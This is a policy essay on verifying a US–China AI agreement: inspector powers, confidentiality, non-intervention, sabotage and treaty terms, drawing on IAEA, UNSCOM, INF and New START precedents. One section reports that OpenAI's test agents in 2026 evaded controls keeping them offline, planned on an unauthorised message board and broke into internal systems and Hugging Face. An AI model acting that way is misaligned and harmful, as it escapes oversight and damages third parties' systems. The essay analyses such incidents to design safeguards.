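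These rules would transfer easily to an AI laboratory. An inspector who wanted to see a cluster's job records would ask an engineer to run the search and would watch the result without typing anything. But an inspector who only reads can still hamper the work. Engineers who know that a rival government reads their messages will probably write less down and settle more in conversation, which would slow them and leave the inspectors with poorer records. Limiting inspectors to job records and power data would largely avoid this problem, which is another reason to prefer those checks to whole-lab inspection where they are sufficient.

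### Whether inspectors may halt a run

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models with reduced safeguards. The models got round controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible. The agents planned the break-in over several days on an unauthorised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models.

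OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the attack to 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

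If Chinese inspectors with read-only access had been in the building and noticed the message board on the first day, under the IAEA's rules they could have reported it but not ordered anyone to stop. Paragraph 11 of the early safeguards rules bars the agency from asking a state to stop building or operating a plant unless the Board explicitly decides to. INFCIRC/153 allows the Board to call on a state to act "without delay", but only after a report from the Director General. Nuclear inspectors can work at that pace because, by the IAEA's own planning estimate, even a state that has diverted plutonium metal needs about a week to make a bomb component, whereas the attack on Hugging Face was over in three days.

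The main argument for a power to halt is speed. The company responsible may also be the worst judge of its own warning signs, because it has schedules to keep and is used to its models behaving oddly. The harm can also cross borders, and a government whose hospitals might be a target has a fair claim to more than a copy of the report. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government health-statistics portal, though an Australian review found that it had not reached any sensitive personal data. The same article quotes a UN scientific panel that called the Hugging Face incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control of AI.

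One argument for limiting inspectors to reporting is that the power to order halts would let a rival's inspectors stop a company's work. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, stopping 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day, and a ten-day halt just before a product launch might be worth far more than that to a competitor. Inspectors would also make honest mistakes, because agents in a cybersecurity test are supposed to attack something, and this can look like an escape. Suppose a company runs 1,000 such tests a year and agents escape in two of them. If inspectors correctly recognise 95% of escapes but wrongly see one in 1% of the harmless tests, they will order about 12 halts, about ten of them during harmless tests.

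Halts also tend to affect more than their target. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after a report that someone had bypassed their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. An order from a foreign inspector, who knows the company's systems less well than its own government does, could also have wider effects than intended.

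A subtler objection to letting inspectors stop a run is that, if they let it continue, the company can later argue that they implicitly approved it. To protect themselves, inspectors would then have a reason to stop anything doubtful.

It is also far from certain that inspectors would have noticed in time. OpenAI had full access to its own systems and missed the signs. After the event, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, already knowing what they were looking for. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to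 13 July. This excluded the weeks in which the behaviour had formed, so a treaty should not let a company choose the period that inspectors examine.

The AI Frontiers essay proposes that inspectors with read-only access limit how long agents may work unsupervised and prevent AI systems from starting training runs. The company would have to carry out the inspectors' instructions, and the essay does not explain what happens if it refuses.

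A narrower power would keep most of the benefit of a halt. The agreement could list a few triggering events, such as an agent reaching an outside network without permission or using credentials that nobody gave it. An inspector who saw one would send the same notice to a named duty officer at the company and to both governments at the same time. The officer would have an hour to cut the affected machines off from outside networks or explain in writing why not. Work could continue inside the building, and the isolation would end after 72 hours unless the host government extended it.

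Inspectors would then never touch a control, which is consistent with the IAEA's rule, and after a false alarm the company would lose some hours of connection instead of millions of dollars. The host government could still refuse, but only in front of the other party. Isolation would not have protected OpenAI's internal systems from the agents, though it would have protected Hugging Face if anyone had triggered it in time.

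An automatic alarm would probably do more than any inspector. According to OpenAI's technical report, the guardrails it already uses on its commercial products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can rerun the July incident to check it. But it suggests an obligation to keep those guardrails on during internal tests, which inspectors could easily verify.

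### Using what inspectors learn for nothing else

Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 forbids the IAEA to pass what it learns to any state, apart from specific information that the Board needs. A joint AI body like the one Scher and colleagues propose would instead give both governments everything it learns. The promise would therefore have to bind governments, including their intelligence agencies, and the UN's inspections in Iraq show how little a government may feel bound by one.

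The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM relied on governments to lend it experts and equipment. Iraq complained for years that the United States was using UNSCOM to spy. UNSCOM and the United States answered that Iraq's concealment had made intrusive methods necessary.

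In January 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported, from sources in UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan's office, that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to gather information on Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this information had helped it choose targets for air strikes the previous month. The Clinton administration then admitted part of this, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. At UNSCOM's request, the United States had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. It gave the intercepted material about forbidden weapons to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, and kept the rest.

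*'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that officials described the rest as a byproduct and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam. They blamed Iraq for using the same units to hide weapons and to guard the regime. Butler answered the charge of spying with "Absolutely not!", according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999).

In March, Gellman (1999) described a second operation in The Washington Post, one that UNSCOM's leaders had not known about. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi arms sites, and until 1996 inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. Then, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman's anonymous sources, the American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives, and had hidden antennas in them that picked up ordinary Iraqi military communications unrelated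 to forbidden weapons. American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting arms control, but had thought discovery unlikely and the stakes high enough to justify the risk.

The US government never confirmed the second operation. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the White House spokesman David Leavy insisted that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether UNSCOM had known. Other spokesmen stopped repeating their earlier flat denials. Rolf Ekeus, who had chaired UNSCOM until 1997, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians kept taking the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, alleged that a team including nine CIA officials had been in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it. He did not offer proof for all his claims.

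It is hard to say how much harm the revelations did by themselves. Iraq had already stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and UNSCOM's staff left Baghdad just before the December air strikes. The reports therefore did not end the inspections, but they made it much harder to restart them under the same name. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. Butler, already criticized in the Security Council, announced that he would not seek another term. In March 1999 a UN panel recommended that UNSCOM employ its own inspectors wherever possible, instead of borrowing them from governments, and use monitoring only for the Council's purposes (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). That December the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC.

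The State Department's spokesman argued that Iraq was a unique case because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. He had a point. Suppose spying under cover of inspection is worth *B* to a government, others would discover it with probability *q*, and the government would then lose *L*. Spying is worthwhile if *B* is greater than *q* × *L*. In Iraq's case, American officials thought *q* was small, and much of the damage fell on the UN. In a joint AI body, the other side could throw the inspectors out, and the spying government would lose its own access to its rival's laboratories. If that made *L* five times as large as *B*, a 20% chance of discovery would be enough to deter it.

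But the chance of discovery may well be lower than that. Some UNSCOM technicians noticed strange bursts of radio traffic when American spy planes flew over, but they did not work out the source. An Iranian agent in Baghdad guessed what was happening, and British intelligence intercepted his message and asked the Americans about it in May 1997. Gellman's sources said the Americans gave no explanation. The public learned of the operation from a newspaper nearly two years later.

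UNSCOM's cameras are a warning for AI in particular, because the least intrusive ways of checking a compute cap rely on meters and other devices that one party builds and the other installs. A rule for sampling the devices would help. For example, the inspecting party could deliver 20 identical meters, and the host could take apart ten chosen at random and install the rest. If two of the 20 contained hidden equipment, the host would have a 76% chance of opening at least one of them. The host would still have to recognise the hidden equipment, which Iraqi technicians failed to do if Gellman's sources were right.

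Inspectors who watch AI agents would also see dangerous material in their normal work. The logs of the July attack presumably contain working methods for breaking into computers. Biometric Update describes a proposal by the legal scholar Federico Fusco that would require evaluators to keep such findings confidential. A joint body would need the same rule, with an exception that lets inspectors warn the owners of vulnerable systems.

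### Staying out of internal affairs

The best-known rule against intervention is Article 2(7) of the UN Charter. It bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but exempts enforcement measures that the Security Council orders. UNSCOM rested on such an order, so Iraq could not rely on the article to resist it. The article restrains only the UN, so it would not bind a body that the United States and China set up themselves. It would be more likely to apply to a body inside the UN system. Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards in September, and pointed to the IAEA for verification.

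States have a separate duty under customary law not to intervene in each other's affairs. The International Court of Justice defined this duty in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), a case Nicaragua brought against the United States for supporting the contras, a rebel force that was trying to bring down the Nicaraguan government. The Court held that intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion and concerns a matter that a state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy. By twelve votes to three, the judges found that the United States had broken the rule by arming, training and financing the contras.

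By this test, an inspection that a government has agreed to is not intervention. According to the same judgment, international law limits a state's armaments only if the state accepts the limit. A government that signs a cap on training runs has likewise accepted a limit, so it can no longer claim that the size of those runs is purely its own business. It can still make that claim about matters the agreement does not mention.

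The customary rule against intervention prohibits only coercive interference, so it is too narrow to rely on. Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". If American inspectors asked to test a Chinese model's answers about politics, Beijing would call it meddling, but the rule would not prohibit it because a request is not coercion. The same goes for a whistleblower programme that invited Chinese engineers to report on their employers to a joint body. Both governments would therefore need to write down what they consider off limits. Political content would be an obvious item, since inspectors can test a model's skill at cyberattacks without it.

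American chip controls would be the most awkward item to negotiate. The judges in the Nicaragua case declined to treat American economic pressure as unlawful intervention, although the United States had stopped aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90% and imposed a trade embargo. China could not easily argue that chip controls break the customary rule against intervention, so it might ask for a wider promise that covers them, which Washington would almost certainly refuse. It would be easier to agree on a narrower promise that neither side will use the inspection body's findings to decide whom to put under export controls. Even that would be hard to check, because officials could claim that they had learned the same thing elsewhere.

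### Leaving satellites alone

During the Cold War, Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control agreements. Belfield recalls that the two sides worked around this in the early 1970s by relying on satellites, seismographs and other intelligence. This worked only if neither side interfered with the other's monitoring systems, known as "national technical means", so the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned such interference and any deliberate concealment meant to defeat them. The INF Treaty also required each side, on request, to open the roofs of certain missile shelters and display the launchers.

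The ten clauses against interference and seven bans on concealment in Andersson Sundén and colleagues' database are all bilateral. The 1996 test-ban treaty is an exception, and so is the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which 22 states signed and which forbids both interference and concealment. The precedents therefore give no reason to think that only two rivals can make such promises to each other, and the Uppsala group itself wants a multilateral AI treaty to include one.

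The promise not to interfere with national technical means is hard to extend to AI. Satellites can detect a data centre's cooling equipment and power lines, and a promise not to jam the satellites would be simple. But states also monitor each other by breaking into computer networks. If those break-ins counted as protected national technical means, a company that expelled a foreign hacker from its systems would put its own government in breach. The older treaties protected only methods consistent with generally recognised principles of international law, and states would argue at length over whether hacking qualifies. An AI agreement should protect only named methods that work from outside the other party's territory, such as satellite imagery.

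A ban on concealment needs similar care, because companies encrypt their network traffic and put roofs over their machines for ordinary reasons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty exempted existing construction practices, so a shipyard could keep using its sheds. An AI agreement could forbid parties from changing how they build, power or cool their data centres in order to defeat monitoring. A party that moved a data centre underground the year after signing would then need to justify the move.

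### Sabotage as the fallback

The two governments would presumably also promise not to sabotage each other's AI projects. Yet AI Frontiers, which makes the most detailed case for inspection, relies on sabotage if inspection fails. If either country refused or withdrew access, the essay argues, the other could still slow its progress through export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or covert cyberattacks. It suggests poisoning training data or attacking chips with malware like Stuxnet, which was discovered in 2010 and had damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It also warns that retaliatory sabotage could escalate into wider conflict.

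The promise and the threat are logically compatible. A government can promise not to interfere with its rival's laboratories for as long as it is allowed to inspect them, and a rival that fears sabotage then has one more reason to keep allowing inspections. Inspection may also weaken the motive for an attack. In the inequality above, *B* becomes the value of delaying the rival. A government gains less from a delay if it can see its rival keeping to the cap, though it may gain more if it discovers that it is falling behind.

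In practice, keeping a cyberattack in reserve undermines the promise not to intervene in two ways. An attack on a well-defended laboratory takes months to prepare, so the government has to break in while the agreement is still working. The victim can't tell from the intruder's code whether the aim is to spy, prepare an attack or carry one out. Inspectors would also come under suspicion, because learning how a company stores its data and schedules its chips shows them where an attack would do damage.

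Sabotage would also be hard to prove. Large training runs fail for many ordinary reasons, such as broken chips and faulty data, and a well-made attack would look like one of these failures. Stuxnet showed operators normal readings while it damaged their centrifuges. If an investigation could identify a saboteur only one time in ten, then by the same inequality, the promise would hold by itself only if the saboteur's loss from discovery were more than ten times its gain from the delay.

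Sabotage can cast suspicion on inspectors, as it did in Iran. In September 2012 the country's nuclear chief, Fereydoun Abbasi, told the IAEA's annual conference that explosives had cut the power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant the month before. Inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit the next morning. He asked whether the two events were connected and suggested that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the agency. He gave no evidence of a link, but the agency could not disprove one.

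Two governments that took the promise seriously could extend it to preparing to intervene, by banning any intrusion into the systems that control training, whatever its purpose. They could also agree to investigate suspicious failures together, with the company keeping its logs and a sample of the failed chips for both sides to examine. Neither government is likely to stop spying on the other's laboratories, so the ban would have to cover only the machines that run or schedule training. Even this would be a large concession from intelligence agencies, and a company might hesitate to show a rival's experts how its training run failed.

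## Time limits, renewal and exit

A government that would refuse permanent foreign inspectors may accept them for a few years. An end date also gives both sides a chance to drop or revise an agreement that has turned out badly. But each government then knows how long it must wait before it can do what the agreement forbids, and a government that expects the agreement to end may see little point in keeping to it until then.

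### What can end, and what is left

Negotiators can set an end date for the whole agreement, for a single obligation or for the right to inspect. They can also set no date and let each party withdraw after giving notice.

| What ends | What continues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement | Only what the parties have agreed will outlast it | New START, in February 2026 |
| One obligation (a sunset) | The other obligations, and the checks on them | Iran's ten-year limit on centrifuges |
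| The right to inspect | The obligation, without inspectors | The INF Treaty after 13 years |
| One party's membership, after it withdraws | The agreement among the others, if there are at least two | The American withdrawal from the INF Treaty in 2019 |

The INF Treaty set different durations for different provisions. In the Reagan Library's text, the ban on missiles had no end date, but either side could withdraw on six months' notice. The right to inspect lasted 13 years. The right to ask the other side to open its shelter roofs lasted three years, or until a treaty on strategic weapons took effect, if that came sooner.

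### Why states choose finite terms

Most agreements have an end date. Koremenos (2016) reports in *The Continent of International Law* that over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones in a random sample from the UN's treaty register ran for a finite term. States choose this deliberately. The book's first chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, notes that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party normally has no right to leave a treaty that has no clause on ending or leaving it.

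Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, attributes the choice of a time limit to uncertainty about who will gain. Suppose the United States and China consider a cap on training runs. The cap might help China by stopping American companies from using their larger stock of chips, or it might help the United States if American engineers get better models from the same compute. Neither government knows which, and under a permanent agreement the loser would be stuck with the cap, so both might refuse to sign. With a five-year term, each risks only five years and can then bargain again, knowing how the cap has worked.

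In her formal model of this, from *Loosening the ties that bind* (2001), the parties learn from experience how the gains are divided. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more they want a limited term and a renegotiation. This preference weakens when outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, which she calls noise, because the parties then learn little from a trial period. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, also predicted that finite terms would be more common where states dislike risk, and less common where such terms are burdensome. Her sample of agreements supported these predictions.

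When the Non-Proliferation Treaty was negotiated in the 1960s, states such as West Germany and Japan could not tell whether giving up nuclear weapons would also handicap their civilian nuclear industries. The treaty was therefore set to run for 25 years from 1970, after which a conference would decide by majority vote whether to extend it permanently or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 the conference made it permanent.

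On this theory an AI agreement should have a short term, since it is very uncertain who would gain. But noise is large too. If a country fell behind after three years under a cap, its leaders would struggle to tell whether the cap, a rival's new algorithm or a chip shortage was to blame. The theory explains what states choose, which may differ from what works. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the existing legal setting matters as well, which may incline negotiators to copy the terms of earlier treaties.

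### Whether a known end invites cheating

The opposing view is that states make their promises credible by limiting their own ability to break them. A government has less to lose by cheating in the last year of an agreement, because the agreement is about to end anyway.

A simple model shows how much the chance of renewal matters. Two governments each receive 3 units of value a year while both comply, and 1 each if neither does. A government that cheats while the other complies receives 5 that year. Each values a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff today. The other side always discovers cheating within a year, and the agreement then ends for good.

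If the agreement is certain to end after five years, cheating in the fifth year brings a payoff of 5 instead of 3 and has no later consequences, so both governments cheat. In the fourth year, both know they will cheat in the fifth, so they have no future cooperation to protect and cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the agreement fails from the start.

Now suppose the parties renew with probability *p* each time a term ends. Cheating in the last year still gains 5 − 3 = 2, but it throws away the chance of another term. A year under the agreement is worth 3 − 1 = 2 more than a year without it. Let *W* be the extra value of a new term, including any later renewals, at the moment the term begins. A government that complies in the last year has a chance *p* of receiving *W* a year later, so compliance pays if

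0.9*pW* ≥ 2

With one-year terms, a new term brings 2 at once and a chance *p* of another term a year later:

*W* = 2 + 0.9*pW*, so *W* = 2 / (1 − 0.9*p*)

Putting this into the condition gives 1.8*p* ≥ 2 − 1.8*p*, so *p* must be at least 2/3.6, or about 0.56.

With five-year terms, a new term brings 2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) = 8.19, and the next one begins five years later, when payoffs count for 0.9⁵ = 0.59:

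*W* = 8.19 + 0.59*pW*, so *W* = 8.19 / (1 − 0.59*p*)

The condition becomes 7.37*p* ≥ 2 − 1.18*p*, so *p* must be at least 2/8.55, or about 0.23. Earlier years are safer than the last one, because a cheat would also lose the rest of the term.

Two governments that both think renewal has a 50% chance would therefore comply with a five-year agreement but break a one-year one. The table gives the lowest chance of renewal at which complying is the better choice, for agreements of other lengths and for different kinds of inspection. The last column assumes that the yearly payoffs are spread evenly over the year.

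| Length of term | Inspectors find cheating within a year | They find it only half the time | They find it within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| 2 years | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 5 years | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Detecting violations quickly helps more than setting a long term. One-year terms with detection in three months need about the same chance of renewal as five-year terms with detection in a year. Negotiators who want short terms therefore have a strong reason to insist on continuous meters.

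The model leaves out several things that matter for AI. It assumes that cheating is worth the same every year. If a lone cheat received 10 instead of 5, the five-year threshold would rise from 0.23 to 0.61, and American and Chinese leaders may well expect a secret breakthrough to be worth more than 10. The model also gives both sides equal payoffs that they know in advance. This removes the uncertainty that, according to Koremenos, makes finite terms attractive, so the model will always favour the longest term.

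The model treats the chance of renewal as fixed, but voters can change it. Buisseret and Bernhardt's *Re-election and Renegotiation* starts from the problem that a government facing an election may sign agreements that its successor will not honour. The model also leaves out preparation that the cap allows. A government can buy chips, build data centres and collect training data while complying, then start a huge training run as soon as the cap expires.

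### Inspections that stopped before the treaty did

The INF Treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185. The decline made sense because both sides had destroyed their declared missiles by 1991, leaving less and less to check. The inspections ended in 2001, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, but the ban on the missiles continued.

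In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty. Russia denied it, and no inspectors had the right to investigate. The evidence came from American intelligence, much of it secret, and NATO's members did not formally endorse the charge until December 2018. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019 and the treaty lapsed six months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

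Longer inspections under the original rights would probably not have settled the dispute. Those rights covered listed missile bases and the gates of a factory that assembled ballistic missiles, and the disputed weapon was a cruise missile from a different factory. Inspectors would also have needed wider rights. But a body that was already working would have had trained staff and agreed procedures that the two governments could have extended to a new site. The treaty's consultative commission still existed, but it could only discuss the accusation.

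New START took effect on 5 February 2011 and was to last ten years unless a later agreement replaced it. The parties could extend it by up to five years, and either could withdraw on three months' notice (full text in NTI's *New START Treaty*). In late 2020 President Trump offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia refused. The two countries agreed to the full five-year extension on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed.

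Both sides had already halted inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying Russia could not allow American inspections of its nuclear sites at such a time. The treaty provided for withdrawal but not for suspension. Russia also stopped sending data, and the United States then did the same. The treaty's limits lasted nearly six years longer than the inspections.

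In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's main limits for one more year, without verification. Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied to it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called it a "bad deal", and US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno hinted that a further extension might not have been legal, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Later that month another American official told an audience in Washington that he knew of no informal agreement to keep the limits, RFE/RL reported.

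In September the Kremlin said talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. But *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article about the meeting in the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports no agreement between them on a new treaty. It cites only a Russian military analyst, Igor Korotchenko, who said Moscow was ready to negotiate one that would bring back mutual inspections.

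The simple model does badly on this case. It predicts that both parties would cheat after 2021, when they had used their one extension and were not negotiating a successor. Yet after the suspension, the State Department repeatedly found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though it thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Neither side probably needed to cheat, because each could wait for the treaty to expire and then expand its arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load nuclear weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks, and that both countries could eventually nearly double their deployed arsenals.

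An AI agreement would probably face the same problem. A company with 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP 116 days after a cap expired. New START dealt with this partly by limiting non-deployed launchers, so that neither side could keep a large reserve. Scher and colleagues borrow the idea by letting their Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that nobody can stockpile enough to leave the agreement and race ahead.

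### Iran's sunsets and the snapback

The nuclear deal that Iran made with six powers and the European Union in 2015 gave each obligation its own end date.

| Obligation | Length |
|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 10 years |
| No enrichment above 3.67%, and no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium | 15 years |
| IAEA monitoring of centrifuge parts | 20 years |
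| IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |
| Never to seek nuclear weapons | Permanent |

Monitoring was to continue for years after the limits on Iran expired, the reverse of the order in the INF Treaty. The other parties would therefore have seen Iran expanding its programme even when they could no longer forbid it.

Critics said that Iran could get a bomb by waiting for the deal's limits to expire. President Obama conceded that by the thirteenth year, with advanced centrifuges, Iran might need almost no time to make enough material for one. Defenders answered that a delay of ten to fifteen years was worth having, and that Iran would reach the same point sooner without a deal. Neither claim was tested, because the United States left the deal in May 2018, before any of the limits on enrichment had expired, and Iran began to exceed them the next year.

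The deal also had a way to restore UN sanctions on Iran that a veto could not block, known as snapback. Any participant could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, or the old sanctions would return. A permanent member that wanted to keep the sanctions off therefore needed a majority of the Council and no veto from another permanent member.

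The snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany triggered it on 28 August, seven weeks before the deadline, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Russia and China called the move invalid. An expiring power to punish can cause a crisis, because its holders must use it before it expires or lose it. If a joint AI body had such a power, it would be better for the power to last as long as the obligation it protects.

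### Two UN panels that a veto ended

In August 2015 the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to find out who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Until then the OPCW's investigators there could establish only whether chemical weapons had been used. In October 2017 the mechanism blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, had vetoed the mechanism's renewal two days earlier, objecting among other things that investigators had not visited the site. It vetoed renewal twice more in November, and the mandate ran out that month. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation's own staff identify attackers, but the new team did not publish a finding until April 2020.

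The Council's panel of experts on North Korea ended in a similar way. It had reported on breaches of UN sanctions since 2009, and the Council had renewed it every year. In March 2024, while the panel was looking into arms sales from North Korea to Russia, Russia vetoed the renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia said the panel had lost its objectivity, and also wanted an end date for the sanctions themselves. That October, eleven governments, led by the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up a replacement, which Russia and China reject.

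The UN sanctions on North Korea are still in force. They have no end date, and lifting them would take a new Security Council resolution, which the United States could veto. The panel that monitored the sanctions no longer exists because its mandate had an end date, and extending it took a new resolution, which Russia could veto.

The yearly renewal also gave the member with the least interest in the panel a chance to demand something for its vote. If each of the five permanent members had a 5% chance of blocking a renewal in any year, independently of the others, a body with one-year terms would have a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of surviving each renewal and a 36% chance of surviving four in a row.

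### How long an AI body should last

The speed of AI development is a reason to keep terms short. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put AI's capability cycle at 6 to 24 months, so a ten-year term like New START's would cover 5 to 20 cycles, and a cap that made sense in the first year would be almost meaningless in the last. A one-year term would cover between half a cycle and two cycles. But it takes many months to hire and train inspectors and agree on procedures, and the body would spend much of its time campaigning for renewal.

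The rules should come up for renewal more often than the body itself. The parties could create the body for five years or more, review its caps and list of checks every year, and keep the old rule in force if a review fails. Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years but acknowledge that this may be too slow. Whatever periods the parties choose, a right to inspect should last at least as long as the obligation it is meant to verify.

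American elections also affect the choice of end date. A two-year agreement that began in January 2027 would expire in January 2029, the month a new president takes office. In 2021, President Biden had about two weeks to extend New START before it expired, and he succeeded only because he wanted the full extension and Russia had already agreed to one. An end date at least a year after an inauguration would give an administration with doubts time to decide whether to renew.

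The parties must also decide what happens if nobody acts. Under *lapse unless renewed*, the body ends when its term expires. Under *continuation unless ended*, it carries on until the parties decide to stop it. Suppose two governments each have an 80% chance, independently, of wanting the body to continue when a term ends. The body survives 64% of the time if both must vote to renew it, and 96% of the time if both must vote to end it. In the model above, a 64% chance of survival is barely enough for one-year terms with perfect detection.

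A suspicious government will more readily accept a mandate that lapses unless renewed, because it can get rid of the inspectors by doing nothing. But the body could also end because governments are distracted or because one of them withholds renewal to win concessions. A mandate that continues by default avoids both problems. However, many legislators see a body that no state can end without its rival's consent as a loss of sovereignty, and a useless body could survive for decades.

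As a compromise, the agreement could renew automatically for another term unless one party objects in writing at least a year before it ends. Either government could still stop the inspections, but it would have to do so openly and face questions about its decision for a year. Negotiators could also require a regular finding on whether the inspections are working, much as American regulators reassess their access to Chinese auditors every year.

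The objection to this compromise is that written notice creates a known last year, and in the model both sides cheat during that year. The table suggests that if meters can reveal a breach within weeks, a side that cheats gains little before the other responds. The parties should therefore keep full monitoring running until the last day, and might let the inspectors visit more often once notice arrives. They could also agree that nobody may start a run during that year that would finish after the agreement ends.

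### The 12-month exit rule

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no end date. A party may leave if "extraordinary events", a phrase also used in the INF Treaty and New START, have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it must give 12 months' notice. The notice period is also 12 months in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, but six months in the INF Treaty, three months in New START and 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

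During those 12 months, the leaving state must help the other parties confirm that, after it leaves, it will be unable to build the systems the agreement forbids. It must hand over or destroy all its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the others may take "protective actions" against it, which can include cyberattacks and air strikes. Scher and colleagues say that these measures go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. They defend the measures by pointing to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

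The rule is logical if one accepts that a superintelligence built by any country could kill everyone, because a country that left with the chips could restart the race. It would also remove the incentive to wait for the agreement to end, since countries would gain nothing when it did.

The United States and China seem much less likely to obey it. A government gives notice of withdrawal because it thinks the agreement threatens its vital interests, which is when it is least likely to surrender its whole AI industry. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give for an H100, two million chips would be worth about $62 billion, not counting the harm to the hospitals, banks and armies that had come to rely on them. The threat of air strikes might persuade a small country, but it would not be credible between two nuclear powers.

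The rule also has a gap because the chips must go to a place that the Executive Council approves by consensus. If China were leaving, it would still sit on the Council during its notice period and could reject every destination. The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* closes this gap by having the international organisation approve the destination instead.

Before signing, a government will also consider how hard it would be to leave. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to grow stronger gives up more than others by joining an agreement that is hard to leave, because it could otherwise bargain for better terms later. In AI, both sides may expect to grow stronger, since many American officials believe that the United States will extend its lead and Chinese officials may believe that China will catch up. Each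 would then want to be able to leave easily, even if it would like leaving to be hard for the other.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger mechanisms that they left out of the draft. Each government could hold a switch that permanently shuts down the other's chips, or new chips could stop working unless several governments regularly renewed their licences. Either mechanism would shut down a departing country's clusters without anyone having to seize them. But a hacker who found the switch could disable a country's data centres, and a government could threaten to use it in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

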